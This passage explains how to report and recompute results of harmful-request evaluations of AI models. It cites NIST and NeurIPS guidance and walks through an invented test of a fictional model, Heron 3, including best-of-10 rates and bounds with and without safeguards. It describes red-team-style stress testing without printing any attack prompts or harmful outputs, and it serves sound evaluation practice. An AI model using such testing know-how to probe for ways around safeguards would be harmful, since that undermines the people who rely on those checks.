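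NIST, the US standards agency, published two related documents in 2026. AI 800-2 is a draft on automated benchmark tests, and AI 800-3 is about statistical models for evaluation. AI 800-3 separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction determines whether the choice of prompts belongs in the standard error. A third related document, STREAM, is a standard for what AI companies publish about tests of chemical and biological dangers.

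None of this guidance is legally binding. NIST's documents and STREAM are voluntary, and the software engineering guidelines use the word "must" but bind researchers only where a journal or conference adopts them. The checklist of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, comes closest to a binding rule. According to Baltes and colleagues, it requires disclosures with each submission, including the experimental set-up and statistical reporting.

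### A model methods paragraph

Full disclosure doesn't have to take much space. The following paragraph describes an invented experiment on an invented model, Heron 3:

> We tested Heron 3 through its maker's servers from November 3 to 5, 2026. The version listed in every response was heron-3-2026-10-01. We sent 100 harmful requests 20 times each, always in a new conversation and without a system prompt. We set reasoning effort to high and the token limit to 32,000, including reasoning. We left temperature, top-p and top-k at their defaults because the provider accepts no other values, and we set no seed or task budget. Because we tested the product with its safeguards on, we counted the 214 blocked trials as safe. Another 13 trials reached the token limit and 7 came back empty. We left these 20 out of the main figures and calculated bounds by counting all of them as safe, then all as harmful.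 After connection errors, we sent 11 requests again unchanged. The judge was Wren 2.1, an open model, with greedy decoding, batch-invariant software and a limit of 4,000 tokens. It judged each distinct response once and returned no empty verdicts. Two of us read every response it marked as harmful and overruled it on 9, which left 138. The mean rate was 6.9% (standard error 2.0 points, calculated over prompts; bounds 6.9% to 7.9%). The best-of-10 rate was 22.0% (bounds 22.0% to 32.0%). Our public archive contains the prompts, the code and a record of every attempt. We share the text of harmful responses with other researchers on request.

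The team reports a best-of-10 rate but ran 20 trials per prompt, because estimating that rate from only ten stored trials is imprecise. It withholds the harmful text because publishing it could help someone cause harm. Outsiders can still check the arithmetic from the judge's verdicts, but without the full text they can't check whether those verdicts are correct.

### Recomputing the rates from the records

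The archive has one row for each attempt. Four of the rows might look like this:

| Prompt | Trial | Attempt | How it ended | Output tokens | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | connection error | 0 | none |
| 17 | 1 | 2 | finished | 1,204 | harmful |
| 18 | 1 | 1 | token limit | 32,000 | none |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | blocked by safeguards | 0 | safe |

To recompute the rates, a reader removes the 11 attempts that ended in connection errors, since each has a replacement. For each prompt, the reader then counts the trials with a verdict (M) and the harmful ones among them (k). The share of harmful responses is k/M. The estimator for stored trials, 1 − C(M − k, 10) / C(M, 10), gives the chance of at least one harmful response among ten.

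| Harmful responses (k of M) | Number of prompts | Share harmful | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 of 19 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 20 | 12 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 of 20 | 8 | 10% | 76.3% |
| 5 of 20 | 6 | 25% | 98.4% |
| 20 of 20 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

The mean rate is the average of the third column over all 100 prompts:

(12 × 5% + 8 × 10% + 6 × 25% + 4 × 100%) / 100 = 6.9%

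The best-of-10 rate is the average of the last column:

(12 × 50% + 8 × 76.3% + 6 × 98.4% + 4 × 100%) / 100 = 22.0%

The upper bounds come from counting the 20 unfinished trials as harmful. Each was on a different prompt, and none of those prompts had produced a harmful response, so each of the 20 prompts goes from 0 harmful responses in 19 finished trials to 1 in 20. This adds 1 point to the mean rate but 10 points to the best-of-10 rate. The team could narrow the bounds by rerunning the 13 truncated trials with a higher token limit.

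Readers can also use the same records to estimate Heron 3's rate of harmful responses without its safeguards, which the team didn't set out to do. They can treat the 214 blocked trials as missing. If all of these and all 20 unfinished trials would have been harmful, there would be 372 harmful responses out of 2,000. The mean rate without safeguards could therefore be anywhere from 6.9% to 18.6%.
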